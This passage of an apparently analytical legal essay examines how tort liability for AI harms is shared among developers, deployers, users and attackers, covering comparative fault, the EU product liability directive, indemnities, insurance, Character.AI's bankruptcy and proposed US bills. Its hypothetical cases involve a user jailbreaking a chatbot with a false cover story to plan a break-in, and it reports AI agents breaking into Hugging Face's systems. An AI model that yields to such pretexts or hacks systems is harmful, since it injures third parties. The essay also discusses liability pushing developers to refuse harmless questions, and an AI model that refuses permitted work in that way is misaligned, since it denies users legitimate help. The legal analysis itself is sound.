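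DaFonte could not sue the ranch, because employers are immune from most claims by injured workers. He argued that the manufacturer should cover the ranch's share. The court disagreed, holding that a defendant's share under the statute depends on the fault of everyone responsible, not just the other defendants. A developer in California can therefore assign blame to a user who has died, disappeared or never been identified, and AB 316 expressly leaves defendants free to present evidence of other people's fault.

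A defendant can also bring in someone the plaintiff chose not to sue. In *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978), a teenager injured in a motorcycle race sued the organisers, who argued that his parents had supervised him badly and should bear part of the loss. The California Supreme Court allowed the organisers to bring that claim. A developer could make the same claim against the parents of a teenager harmed by its model, though a jury might react badly to it.

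The attacker himself cannot use California's limit on noneconomic damages. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), where a man died after sheriff's deputies used excessive force, the California Supreme Court held that the limit does not protect someone who commits an intentional tort. A deputy who committed battery was therefore liable for the whole award, although the jury assigned him only 20% of the responsibility. According to GRSM's *California Increases Potential Liability Exposure in Multi-Defendant Cases*, the jury assigned 40% to the dead man and the other 40% to several careless deputies.

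In Case B, this makes the attacker liable for $10 million he doesn't have. The ruling could matter much more if a jury found that a developer had committed an intentional tort. If the Raine family proved that OpenAI had done so, for example, the company could not use section 1431.2 to reduce its share of the noneconomic damages.

### Settling with one defendant

Victims often settle with one defendant and go to trial against another. Suppose the deployer in Case B settles for $2 million, twice what it would owe under several liability. California courts commonly split a settlement in the same proportions as the jury's award, so 40% of the settlement, or $0.8 million, counts towards the economic damages. The developer then owes the other $3.2 million of those damages, plus its own $1.8 million share of the noneconomic damages. The woman collects $7 million, which is $0.6 million more than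 if both companies had gone to trial.

If a deployer settles for more than its share of the noneconomic damages, the plaintiff keeps the extra money under *Rashidi v. Moser* (2014). In that case, the California Supreme Court refused to let a doctor subtract part of another healthcare provider's settlement from the noneconomic damages he owed, because each defendant pays only its own share of those damages. A deployer may still be willing to pay more than its share, because a good-faith settlement protects it from contribution claims and from having to pay all the economic damages.

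### When the user is the victim

Now suppose the user jailbroke the model and injured himself. His loss is also $10 million, and the jury again assigns 60% of the fault to him, 30% to the developer and 10% to the deployer.

Under the traditional American rule of contributory negligence, courts rejected a claim if the victim's own carelessness had contributed to the injury at all. Open Casebook's *XVIII. Defenses* describes the rule and the exceptions judges created because it was so harsh. A few states, including Maryland and Virginia, still apply it to negligence claims.

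California replaced contributory negligence with pure comparative fault in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975). This rule reduces the damages by the victim's percentage of fault but never bars the claim. A user who is 60% at fault for $10 million in damages therefore recovers $4 million. Joint liability does not increase this sum, because the defendants never have to cover the victim's own share.

Most states use modified comparative fault, which bars victims from recovering damages if they were at least 50% at fault in some states, or more than 50% at fault in others. The user in this example recovers nothing under either version.

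In a state with the more lenient version of modified comparative fault, a user who was 50% at fault recovers $5 million, and one who was 51% at fault recovers nothing. In California, that extra percentage point would reduce the user's recovery by only $100,000. Evidence of a jailbreak is therefore especially valuable to a developer in a modified comparative fault state, because the developer can avoid paying anything by persuading the jury to blame the user slightly more than everyone else combined. Some courts, however, have refused to count the user's fault where the defendant had a duty to prevent self-harm.

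### How much blame a criminal receives

Juries assign fault without a formula, usually by considering how badly each party behaved and how much that conduct contributed to the injury. In Case B the attacker behaved far worse than the developer, but a better safeguard might have prevented the attack.

In 2005 Joseph Pryor robbed and murdered James Santelli in a Super 8 motel in Indiana. The owner, Abu Rahmatullah, had employed Pryor, a convicted felon, and had not deactivated Pryor's master keycard after he stopped working there. According to Midpage's *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013), the jury put the damages at $2,070,000. It assigned 97% of the fault to Pryor, 2% to Rahmatullah and 1% to the victim, so the family's award was $41,400. The trial judge thought this division was against the weight of the evidence and ordered a new trial on the percentages. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld that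 order.

In the litigation over the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, by contrast, a New York jury put 68% of the fault on the Port Authority, which owned the building, for poor security in the car park, and 32% on the terrorists. The state's highest court later dismissed the claims because of governmental immunity, but the verdict shows that a defendant cannot rely on a jury to blame the criminal most.

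The choice of liability rule matters more when the jury blames the criminal heavily. If the jury in Case B assigned 97% to the attacker, 2% to the developer and 1% to the deployer, the woman would collect $300,000 under several liability, compared with $4.18 million in California and $10 million under joint and several liability.

### Answering for the attacker's share

Santelli's family wanted the court to adopt section 14 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability (2000). Under that section, a defendant who is liable for a "failure to protect the other from the specific risk of an intentional tort" has to pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. In Case B, the developer would owe its own 30% of the loss plus the wrongdoer's 60%, or $9 million. With the deployer's $1 million, the woman would recover her whole loss.

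The drafters were worried about results like the first verdict in *Santelli*. In a comment quoted in McLane's *The Allocation of Fault Between Intentional and Negligent Tortfeasors*, they note that a jury may assign most of the responsibility to the intentional wrongdoer, "who often will be insolvent". The careless defendant then pays little, even though it had a duty to guard against this kind of crime.

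Indiana's courts disagreed about section 14. An appeals court adopted it in March 2012, reasoning that the motel owner, Rahmatullah, had breached a duty to prevent the very conduct that caused the death (Indiana Office of Court Services, *Santelli v. Rahmatullah*, 2012). The state's Supreme Court rejected it the following year because Indiana's statute defines fault to include intentional acts, had replaced joint liability with several liability, and gives defendants no right of contribution (Indiana Office of Court Services, *Santelli v. Rahmatullah*, 2013). The court thought it would be incongruous to make Rahmatullah pay Pryor's share with no right to recover it from him. Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota take a similar approach, and the Colorado Supreme Court also required juries to divide liability between careless and intentional wrongdoers in *Slack v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2000).

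California has not followed section 14 either. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), an appeals court let a bar reduce its liability for noneconomic damages based on the fault of a man who had attacked a customer. The state Supreme Court considered the case in *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), according to Midpage. Under *Weidenfeller*, the woman in Case B would collect $6.4 million in California.

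Other courts protect victims by not letting the jury compare carelessness with intentional wrongdoing. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that a careless defendant may not reduce its liability by shifting it to a criminal whose act was a foreseeable result of its carelessness. Courts in Kansas have taken the same view. Under this rule, the jury in Case B would divide the whole loss between the companies. If it kept their three-to-one ratio, the developer would owe $7.5 million and the deployer $2.5 million.

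The *Merrill Crossings* rule could matter in the suits over the Florida State University shooting. In 2023, Florida's legislature required juries to consider a criminal's fault in claims against owners and operators of property, but it did not mention software companies. The victims can argue that the older rule still prevents OpenAI from shifting damages to Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman. OpenAI denies any fault, and no court appears to have decided the point.

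### Whether section 14 fits a developer

Section 14 suits a motel better than a chatbot company in some respects. A motel has a recognised duty to protect its guests, whereas the developer in Case B had no relationship with the woman. The developer can also argue that its safeguards were not aimed at any "specific risk", because they cover thousands of dangers, from forged documents to poisons. And the section's wording covers a failure to protect, while the woman's complaint is partly that the model actively helped.

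The last point is a poor reason to reduce the developer's liability. It would be strange if a company that failed to stop an attacker had to pay his share of the damages, while a company whose product helped him plan the attack did not. A safeguard can also cover many dangers, including break-ins, and still be specific about each one.

Section 14 also gives developers a better incentive than several liability does. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would certainly prevent the $10 million loss in Case B. Under the Hand formula, a developer that doesn't install it is careless. But under several liability the developer would pay only $3 million in damages, so it would save money by leaving the safeguard out. Under section 14 it would pay $9 million, so installing the safeguard would be cheaper.

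The drawback is that a developer might pay millions for a small mistake. If the jury found the developer only 2% at fault and the attacker 97%, section 14 would still make the developer liable for $9.9 million. A developer facing such awards might have its model refuse everyone who claimed to be a security consultant, including the honest ones. A court could reduce this problem by applying section 14 only where the developer had a specific warning, such as a letter naming the attacker and his victim. The developer would then know about a particular danger to a particular person, much as a motel owner does when a guest reports a prowler.

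Section 14 would not help the man in Case C, because he injured himself and nobody committed an intentional tort against him.

### The European Union's rule on shared causation

Third-party victims depend least on the attacker's ability to pay under the new European directive. Under Article 13 of Directive (EU) 2024/2853, a third party's part in the damage does not reduce a company's liability. If the woman in Case B established a defect, by evidence or presumption, she could therefore recover her whole loss from the developer, whether the attacker was 60% or 97% to blame.

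In a recital to the EU directive, the European Parliament and Council give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. A jailbreak is similar, since the attacker uses a weakness that the developer left in its product. An injured person's award might be smaller than in America, because the directive covers noneconomic losses only as far as national law compensates them.

The rule is different for victims who share the blame, because Article 13 allows a court to reduce or refuse their compensation. It sets no percentages, so a user who was 60% to blame might recover €4 million of a €10 million loss, or nothing, depending on the national court. In Case C, a European court would have to decide whether the man was at fault for telling the model that his questions were for a story.

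Article 12 makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. A deployer can easily become one of them, because a business that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on a product is treated as a manufacturer. The home-security company would therefore be liable for the full loss if it sold the chatbot under its own brand. If the developer were based outside the Union, the victim could also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative.

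A company that has compensated the victim can seek repayment from the others under national law. But a business that builds a small company's software into its product can agree in the contract to give up this right. If the home-security company had agreed to this with a start-up that supplied its model, the security company would bear the whole loss, even if the only defect was in the model.

### Contracts between the developer and the deployer

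American companies have more freedom to shift the loss by contract. A developer's agreement with business customers often caps the developer's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous year. The cap does not bind the woman in Case B, who never signed the agreement, but it can determine which company ends up paying her.

Suppose she collects the full $10 million from the deployer under joint and several liability. Without a contract, the deployer could recover $7.5 million from the developer. If the deployer paid $50,000 a year for the model and the cap covers contribution claims, it can recover only $50,000 and bears $9.95 million of a loss for which it was 10% at fault. A cap on claims "under this agreement" may not cover contribution claims. If she collects from the developer first, the cap does not help the deployer, which may still have to contribute $2.5 million.

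Some developers indemnify business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, meaning they promise to defend the customer and pay its losses, but only under certain conditions. Microsoft's promise, announced in September 2023, required customers to use its content filters and other guardrails. OpenAI's business terms have excluded cases where the customer or its end users disabled or ignored safety features. These promises concern copyright, not bodily injury, but a contract could set the same condition for injury claims.

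A deployer should check whose conduct makes the indemnity lapse. If it lapses only when the deployer switches off a safeguard, the home-security company in Case B is covered. If it also lapses when an end user gets around a safeguard, the company loses its cover because of the attacker's lie, in the kind of case where it most needs that cover.

Such a clause can also turn the two companies against each other. The developer has reason to call the attacker's prompt a jailbreak, because that may reduce its share of the blame and cancel the indemnity. The deployer has reason to reply that the safeguard barely worked, so one sentence about a consulting job didn't bypass anything. The woman's lawyers could then use the deployer's expert to show that the developer was careless.

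### Insurance

Whether a victim receives any money often depends on liability insurance. The attacker's household policy would probably not pay for the break-in, because insurers normally exclude harm the insured person intended, and California law bars insurance for wilful acts. Insurance may cover a careless developer or deployer.

If the woman proved that a company in California had harmed her on purpose, the ruling in *B.B.* would make it liable for all her noneconomic damages. But its insurer might then refuse to pay, a problem that GRSM also raises. She might accept that risk if the company had billions of dollars, but she could collect more from a small deployer if it were found negligent instead.

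Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes claims for bodily injury and property damage, as well as for injuries such as defamation. Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because they rely on claims being mostly independent of each other, and one faulty update to a popular model could injure many people at once.

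An exclusion in the deployer's insurance policy also affects the developer. If a small deployer has no insurance and few assets, the woman can recover little of its 10% share under several liability. Under joint and several liability, she can still collect the whole $10 million from the developer, which is then unlikely to get a contribution from the deployer. A developer that expects to be jointly liable may therefore require its business customers to carry insurance that covers AI.

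### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A developer, like an attacker, may be unable to pay damages. Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI and is the main defendant in *Garcia*, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

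Lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's financial trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises figures first reported by 404 Media. The company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff in the first eight months of 2026, and by August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It also cited potential liabilities from litigation. A company in this position might have been unable to pay a large judgment even if it had not filed for bankruptcy.

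The company chose its buyers at an auction in early December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid over $32 million for the app, the brand and the models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of this, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A Disney affiliate bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for some of the legal claims the company holds. The court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December to decide whether to approve the sales, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

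Bankruptcy makes it harder for the injured users and their families to collect this money. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy come first, and people with injury claims normally share what is left with the other unsecured creditors. The October filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not explain how the company would treat the lawsuits.

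Victims may not be able to pursue the buyer either. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as the law allows. A buyer who had to take on every old lawsuit would pay less, leaving less for the creditors. But the app could then continue under the same name while people it had injured could not sue its new owner for what happened before the sale. However, in 2016 a federal appeals court held that a similar order for General Motors could not stop people who had not been properly notified of the sale from suing over faulty ignition switches. The new owner would also be responsible for its own carelessness after taking over.

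A solvent co-defendant is therefore very important. Megan Garcia had also sued Google, whose money does not depend on Character.AI's survival. A bankruptcy filing does not usually pause claims against other companies. She settled before the bankruptcy, and the companies never disclosed who paid.

Case B shows how much the liability rules matter here. Suppose the developer is bankrupt and pays unsecured creditors 20 cents for every dollar they are owed. The deployer can pay whatever it owes, and the attacker still has nothing.

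| Rule | Developer's estate pays | Deployer pays | Woman collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $0.6 million | $1 million | $1.6 million |
| Joint and several liability | $2 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| California's mixed rule | $1.16 million | $3.8 million | $4.96 million |

Under California's rule, the estate pays 20% of the $4 million in economic damages and 20% of the developer's $1.8 million share of the noneconomic damages. The deployer pays the remaining $3.2 million in economic damages and its own $0.6 million in noneconomic damages. A business that builds its product on a struggling developer's model therefore risks paying much more than its own share.

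If the deployer also failed, the woman would recover very little under any of these rules. The European directive allows, but does not require, member states to compensate people whose injuries were caused by companies that are insolvent or no longer exist, preferably without public money.

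## Competing rules for allocating liability

Under ordinary negligence law, the woman in Case A recovers nothing for her liver damage unless she shows that the developer was careless. Scholars and lawmakers have proposed other rules that legislatures could adopt: the developer must prove it was careful, the developer pays regardless of fault, the developer is protected if it meets set standards, or the user pays first.

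### The least-cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to place the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply.

Suppose ten million people use a chatbot, and its developer could prevent $5 million of expected harm from false medical answers with a $2 million safeguard. Users could get the same protection by checking the answers, at a cost of $1 per user. The safeguard would save $3 million overall. Checking would cost $10 million, twice the harm it prevents, so the developer is the least-cost avoider.

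If the law left the loss with the users, they would have little reason to check, because each would have to spend $1 to avoid an average expected loss of 50 cents. In theory they could each pay the developer 20 cents to install the safeguard, but ten million strangers cannot easily negotiate as a group, and few of them know how often the model gets medicines wrong.

The answer changes if only 500,000 users ask about doses and need to check. If each can read the packet at a cost of $1, checking costs $500,000 in total, and users can avoid the harm more cheaply than the developer. But they have to know which answers to check, so the developer may still need to give them a specific warning.

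In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. For hallucinations, this is usually the developer, because it can test a question thousands of times while a user sees one answer.

Few safeguards prevent everything. If this one leaves another $1 million of harm, the five main rules lead to these results:

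| Rule | When the developer pays | Does it install the safeguard? | Who bears the remaining $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The victim proves carelessness | Yes, if victims can usually prove it | Victims |
| Negligence with a presumption | It cannot prove that it was careful | Yes | Victims, if it proves its care |
| Strict liability | Its model caused the harm | Yes | The developer |
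| Safe harbour | It did not meet the standards | Only if the standards require it | Victims |
| Primary liability for users | Rarely | No | Users, along with the preventable $5 million |

### When the user is a criminal

Now suppose the same $2 million safeguard would prevent $5 million of harm from break-ins like the one in Case B. Each attacker could avoid the harm at no cost by not breaking in. On Calabresi's test, they are the least-cost avoiders, and the developer's safeguard is an expensive way to stop something the attackers had no right to do.

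But making the attackers liable prevents harm only if the threat of a lawsuit deters them. A man with $5,000 can lose no more than that in a lawsuit, whether he causes $10,000 of harm or $10 million. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Prison deters some people whom damages do not, so a legislature should count only the harm that remains despite the criminal law. If better policing reduced that harm to $1.5 million, the safeguard would cost more than it saved. If $5 million remains, only the developer can still prevent it at a reasonable cost, which is a good reason to make it liable alongside the attacker. The developer must also bear enough of the loss to make the safeguard worth buying, because under several liability it would pay only its own share of the damages, which could be less than the safeguard costs.

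The man in Case C also could have avoided the harm without buying anything, but someone distressed enough to injure himself is unlikely to stop because a court might later reduce his damages. The developer may therefore be the cheaper avoider in practice, even when the man bears some of the blame.

### Negligence and presumptions

The best argument for negligence is that it requires only precautions whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks. A court can treat the loss of useful answers as a drawback of a stricter safeguard. Negligence law also needs no new statute. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm praised the common law as adaptable to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

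The main objection to a negligence rule is that a court considers only the precautions a victim can identify and prove. If victims can prove carelessness in a quarter of cases, the developer in the example expects to pay $1.25 million for omitting the $2 million safeguard, so it leaves the safeguard out. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) identified another weakness. A careful driver doesn't pay for the accidents he causes, so liability gives him no reason to drive less. Similarly, a careful developer has too little reason to postpone a release or offer its model to fewer people.

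Defenders of a negligence rule can reply that disclosure orders solve much of the problem of proof. A presumption against the developer goes further, because the developer must pay damages unless it proves that it took reasonable care. The hallucination defence then succeeds only if the developer shows what it did to prevent false answers, and evidence of a jailbreak helps only if the developer also shows that the safeguard was reasonable.

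A legislature could apply the presumption only to companies that withhold or destroy evidence, which would spare careful developers whose evidence is missing through no fault of their own. The new EU directive takes roughly this approach to product defects, whereas Chinese law generally leaves the burden of proof on the victim.

US Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed a federal duty of care for AI. Her discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A developer could still argue that a false answer or a jailbreak was unforeseeable, but this would be difficult for common types of either.

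### Strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes the best-known case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. A company that blasts pays for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced models reliably safe, so a court may have no accepted precaution to require. Strict liability would still give developers a reason to look for new precautions, because they would expect to pay for all the harm.

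Weil is most concerned about disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for, and proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. In a hypothetical example, a risky release has one chance in 100,000 of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 million. It has one chance in ten of causing a minor accident first. Punitive damages of $100 million for the minor accident would bring the developer's expected payment to the same $10 million. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which would help if a developer went bankrupt.

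Strict liability would largely remove the hallucination defence. It might not remove the jailbreak defence, because courts disagree about whether strict liability applies when a criminal exploits a dangerous activity. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves stole explosives from a storage site in Alaska and blew up the rest to hide the theft. The state's Supreme Court ruled that the companies responsible for the explosives were strictly liable for the damage to nearby buildings. The woman in Case B could cite that decision, but a court would first have to accept that a chatbot resembles a store of explosives.

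Critics fear that strictly liable developers would block too much. Suppose refusing every question about drug interactions would cost a developer $200,000 in lost subscriptions and prevent $1 million of injuries, but deprive users of answers worth $4 million. Refusing would save the developer money but leave society about $3 million worse off. A court applying negligence law could count the $4 million and would not require the refusal. Weil's supporters could reply that users who value the answers would pay more for a model that gives them. This reply is weaker for free chatbots, and for answers that also benefit other people.

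The law professor Ryan Abbott raised a related objection in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). If a machine's maker pays for every mistake while a person pays only for careless ones, the law discourages people from using the machine even when it makes fewer mistakes. Abbott therefore favours a negligence standard for machines that are safer than people. The objection is strong for a model that has proved safer than a pharmacist, but much weaker for one whose error rate nobody has measured.

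In 2024 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that California's SB 1047 would harm open-source development by making the original developers responsible for other people's misuse. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harms. Li's concern is stronger under strict liability, because someone who gives away a model's weights cannot monitor the users or charge them for the risk. One answer is to limit strict liability to the most dangerous models, whose developers can choose not to publish the weights. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Ohm suggested another limit at the hearing, urging strict liability where AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

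### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker. Durbin said that letting victims sue would force companies to develop products "with safety in mind", according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

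The bill would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. A developer would also be strictly liable for a system that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The victim would have to prove her case by a preponderance of the evidence.

The bill would weaken the hallucination defence because its definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". A developer could no longer argue that a false answer was outside the design because nobody chose it. But the woman in Case A would still have to show a defect. The bill generally requires a claimant who alleges a defective design to prove that a reasonable alternative was available. This requirement may not extend to strict liability, because the clause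 refers to the section on careless design.

The jailbreak defence would depend mainly on whether the user's deception was reasonably foreseeable. The bill defines a deployer broadly enough to include someone who uses a system for personal purposes, and it makes a deployer liable as a developer for harm caused by intentional misuse. The woman in Case B could therefore sue her attacker under the same statute.

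If both the developer and the attacker were liable, the bill would make each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This phrase combines two opposite rules, so a court would have to decide whether the developer in Case B owed the whole $10 million or only its $3 million share.

The bill would also make unreasonable limits on liability in the terms of use unenforceable, so developers would lose some protection from their contracts. A developer could presumably still use a clause forbidding jailbreaks as evidence, because such a clause does not limit liability.

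Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. Lawyers have also criticised the bill for applying to harms that occurred before enactment. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says this may raise concerns about due process and fairness. The sponsors could answer this second criticism by covering only injuries that occur after enactment, and leave the rest of the bill unchanged. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed the bill as introduced, the earliest stage.

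### State strict-liability bills

Senator Victoria Gu's 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, would make developers strictly liable for harm to people who were not using the model. It covers conduct that would be a tort or crime if a human had done it, but not harm that the user intended or should have foreseen. If a chatbot told the woman in Case A the wrong dose for her son, he might have a claim even if the developer had been careful. She would have no such claim for her own injury, because she was the user. The woman in Case B would also have no claim under the bill, because her attacker intended the harm. The bill would remove the hallucination defence against some victims and leave the jailbreak defence almost intact.

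In New York, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel's A 222 would make businesses that operate chatbots liable for misleading, incorrect or harmful information that causes a user financial loss or other demonstrable harm. A deployer could not avoid liability by calling the answer a hallucination, but the bill does little to address jailbreaks. Neither state's bill appears to have become law as of early December 2026.

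Congress could also block some state proposals. In June 2026, a bipartisan group in the House released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its effect on a state liability law would depend on whether courts treated that law as a law about AI development or as ordinary tort law.

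### Safe harbours and the RISE Act

A safe harbour protects a developer that meets standards set in advance. The policy analyst Dean Ball proposes one in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that opted in, and in return those developers would receive protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse. A certified developer's jailbreak defence would then succeed automatically, however easily the user had got around the safeguard.

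Ball's best argument is that experts can set clearer standards than juries, which see one tragedy at a time and may disagree with each other. The main objection is that standards become outdated. If someone invents the $2 million safeguard after the certifier has written its rules, a protected developer has no financial reason to install it. Developers might also look for the most lenient certifier. Ball would let the government withdraw a certifier's authority, but that helps only if officials notice the problem before people are hurt. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 of 2025 originally offered certified developers a defence in injury suits, but it does not appear to have become law.

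Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 12 June 2025. The bill proposes a different kind of safe harbour, which would protect a developer from claims over an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour and a model card describing the model's testing and limitations. It would also have to warn professionals about known ways the model fails.

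Calabresi's test gives this bill some support, because a doctor can often recognise a false dose in seconds, while the woman in Case A cannot. But the bill might make it cheaper for a developer to describe a defect than to repair it. Lummis could reply that professionals would read the disclosures and choose better models. The bill also denies protection for recklessness and for harm that results when a developer fails to update its disclosures within 30 days of finding a serious new failure.

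The RISE Act would turn the hallucination defence into an immunity against claims by a professional's clients. Its definition of an error covers false output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". Oddly, a developer might therefore have immunity for a foreseeable hallucination, but for an unforeseeable one only if the product had also failed at a task it claimed to perform. The bill would not help the developer in Case A, where no professional was involved, or in Case B, where the plan was accurate. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* page showed the bill still in committee in early June 2026.

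### Primary liability for users and the Senate push

The last rule makes the user who caused the harm pay first. It is attractive in Case B because the attacker knew his own purpose and the developer did not. It could also spare honest users from monitoring and refusals. But the woman would recover little if the attacker has no money, and the rule makes no sense in Case A, where the user did nothing wrong.

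A legislature could answer the first objection by making a careless developer pay whatever the attacker cannot. The attacker would remain responsible for the whole loss, the woman would receive her money, and the developer would still have a reason to build the safeguard. The developer could then use the jailbreak defence only to argue that the attacker should pay first.

In the autumn of 2026, several senators proposed liability for both developers and users. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes the push as bipartisan and says it covers civil and criminal liability. At the 30 September hearing where Ohm spoke, Hawley summarised his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". The senators were reacting to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Liu, a witness testified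 that about 700 agents took part.

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced their bill by 1 October, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Its terms appear in a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*:

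- An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause hacking damage.
- A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

The standard for developers resembles negligence. Before the bill appeared, Hawley described liability for "reckless" design, which normally requires the developer to have consciously ignored a danger. A developer that never noticed an obvious weakness could therefore be liable under the bill but not under a recklessness standard.

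Under the bill, a developer could not avoid liability by showing that its agent acted unexpectedly if the developer should have known the agent could hack. This resembles California's AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously. A jailbreak would still be evidence about the safeguards, but it would not automatically excuse the developer. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not affect any of the three hypothetical cases.

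Some Republican senators warned that the United States must not fall behind China. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, replied that a country that severely restricts the internet was unlikely to let rogue agents operate unchecked. His reply weakens the assumption that Chinese developers would face no limits, though it doesn't show that liability has no drawbacks. By October, the Trump administration had also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026) predicts in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that this will cause disputes over who pays.

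Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, on 7 October. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. It would therefore matter most where a developer blames someone else's jailbreak. The draft addresses harm caused by AI agents, so it might not cover a chatbot that only gives advice.

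None of these federal proposals appears to have become law as of early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, although its sponsors can reintroduce it.

### Florida's proposal for criminal penalties

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who is already investigating OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, wants to use criminal law. On 8 September 2026 he called for penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in criminal activity, as Perry (2026) reports in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*. WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that he would target companies with "practical control" over a model's design, training, deployment and safety settings. These companies could face large fines, payments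 to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of their business in Florida.

A test based on control would weaken the jailbreak defence, because a developer that runs its own model still controls the safety settings when a user lies to the model. Someone who has published a model's weights could argue that they no longer have that control. The test is less relevant to hallucinations, since a false answer alone is rarely a crime.

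Uthmeier's best argument is that a fine or suspension could deter a company that treats damages as a business expense. But serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, and Ohm told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws against AI companies. If Florida drops that requirement, developers may refuse many innocent questions to avoid prosecution. If it keeps the requirement, prosecutors will need evidence of what the company's employees knew, such as a warning they ignored. In his announcement, Uthmeier called for legislation, and Florida's next regular session begins in March 2027.
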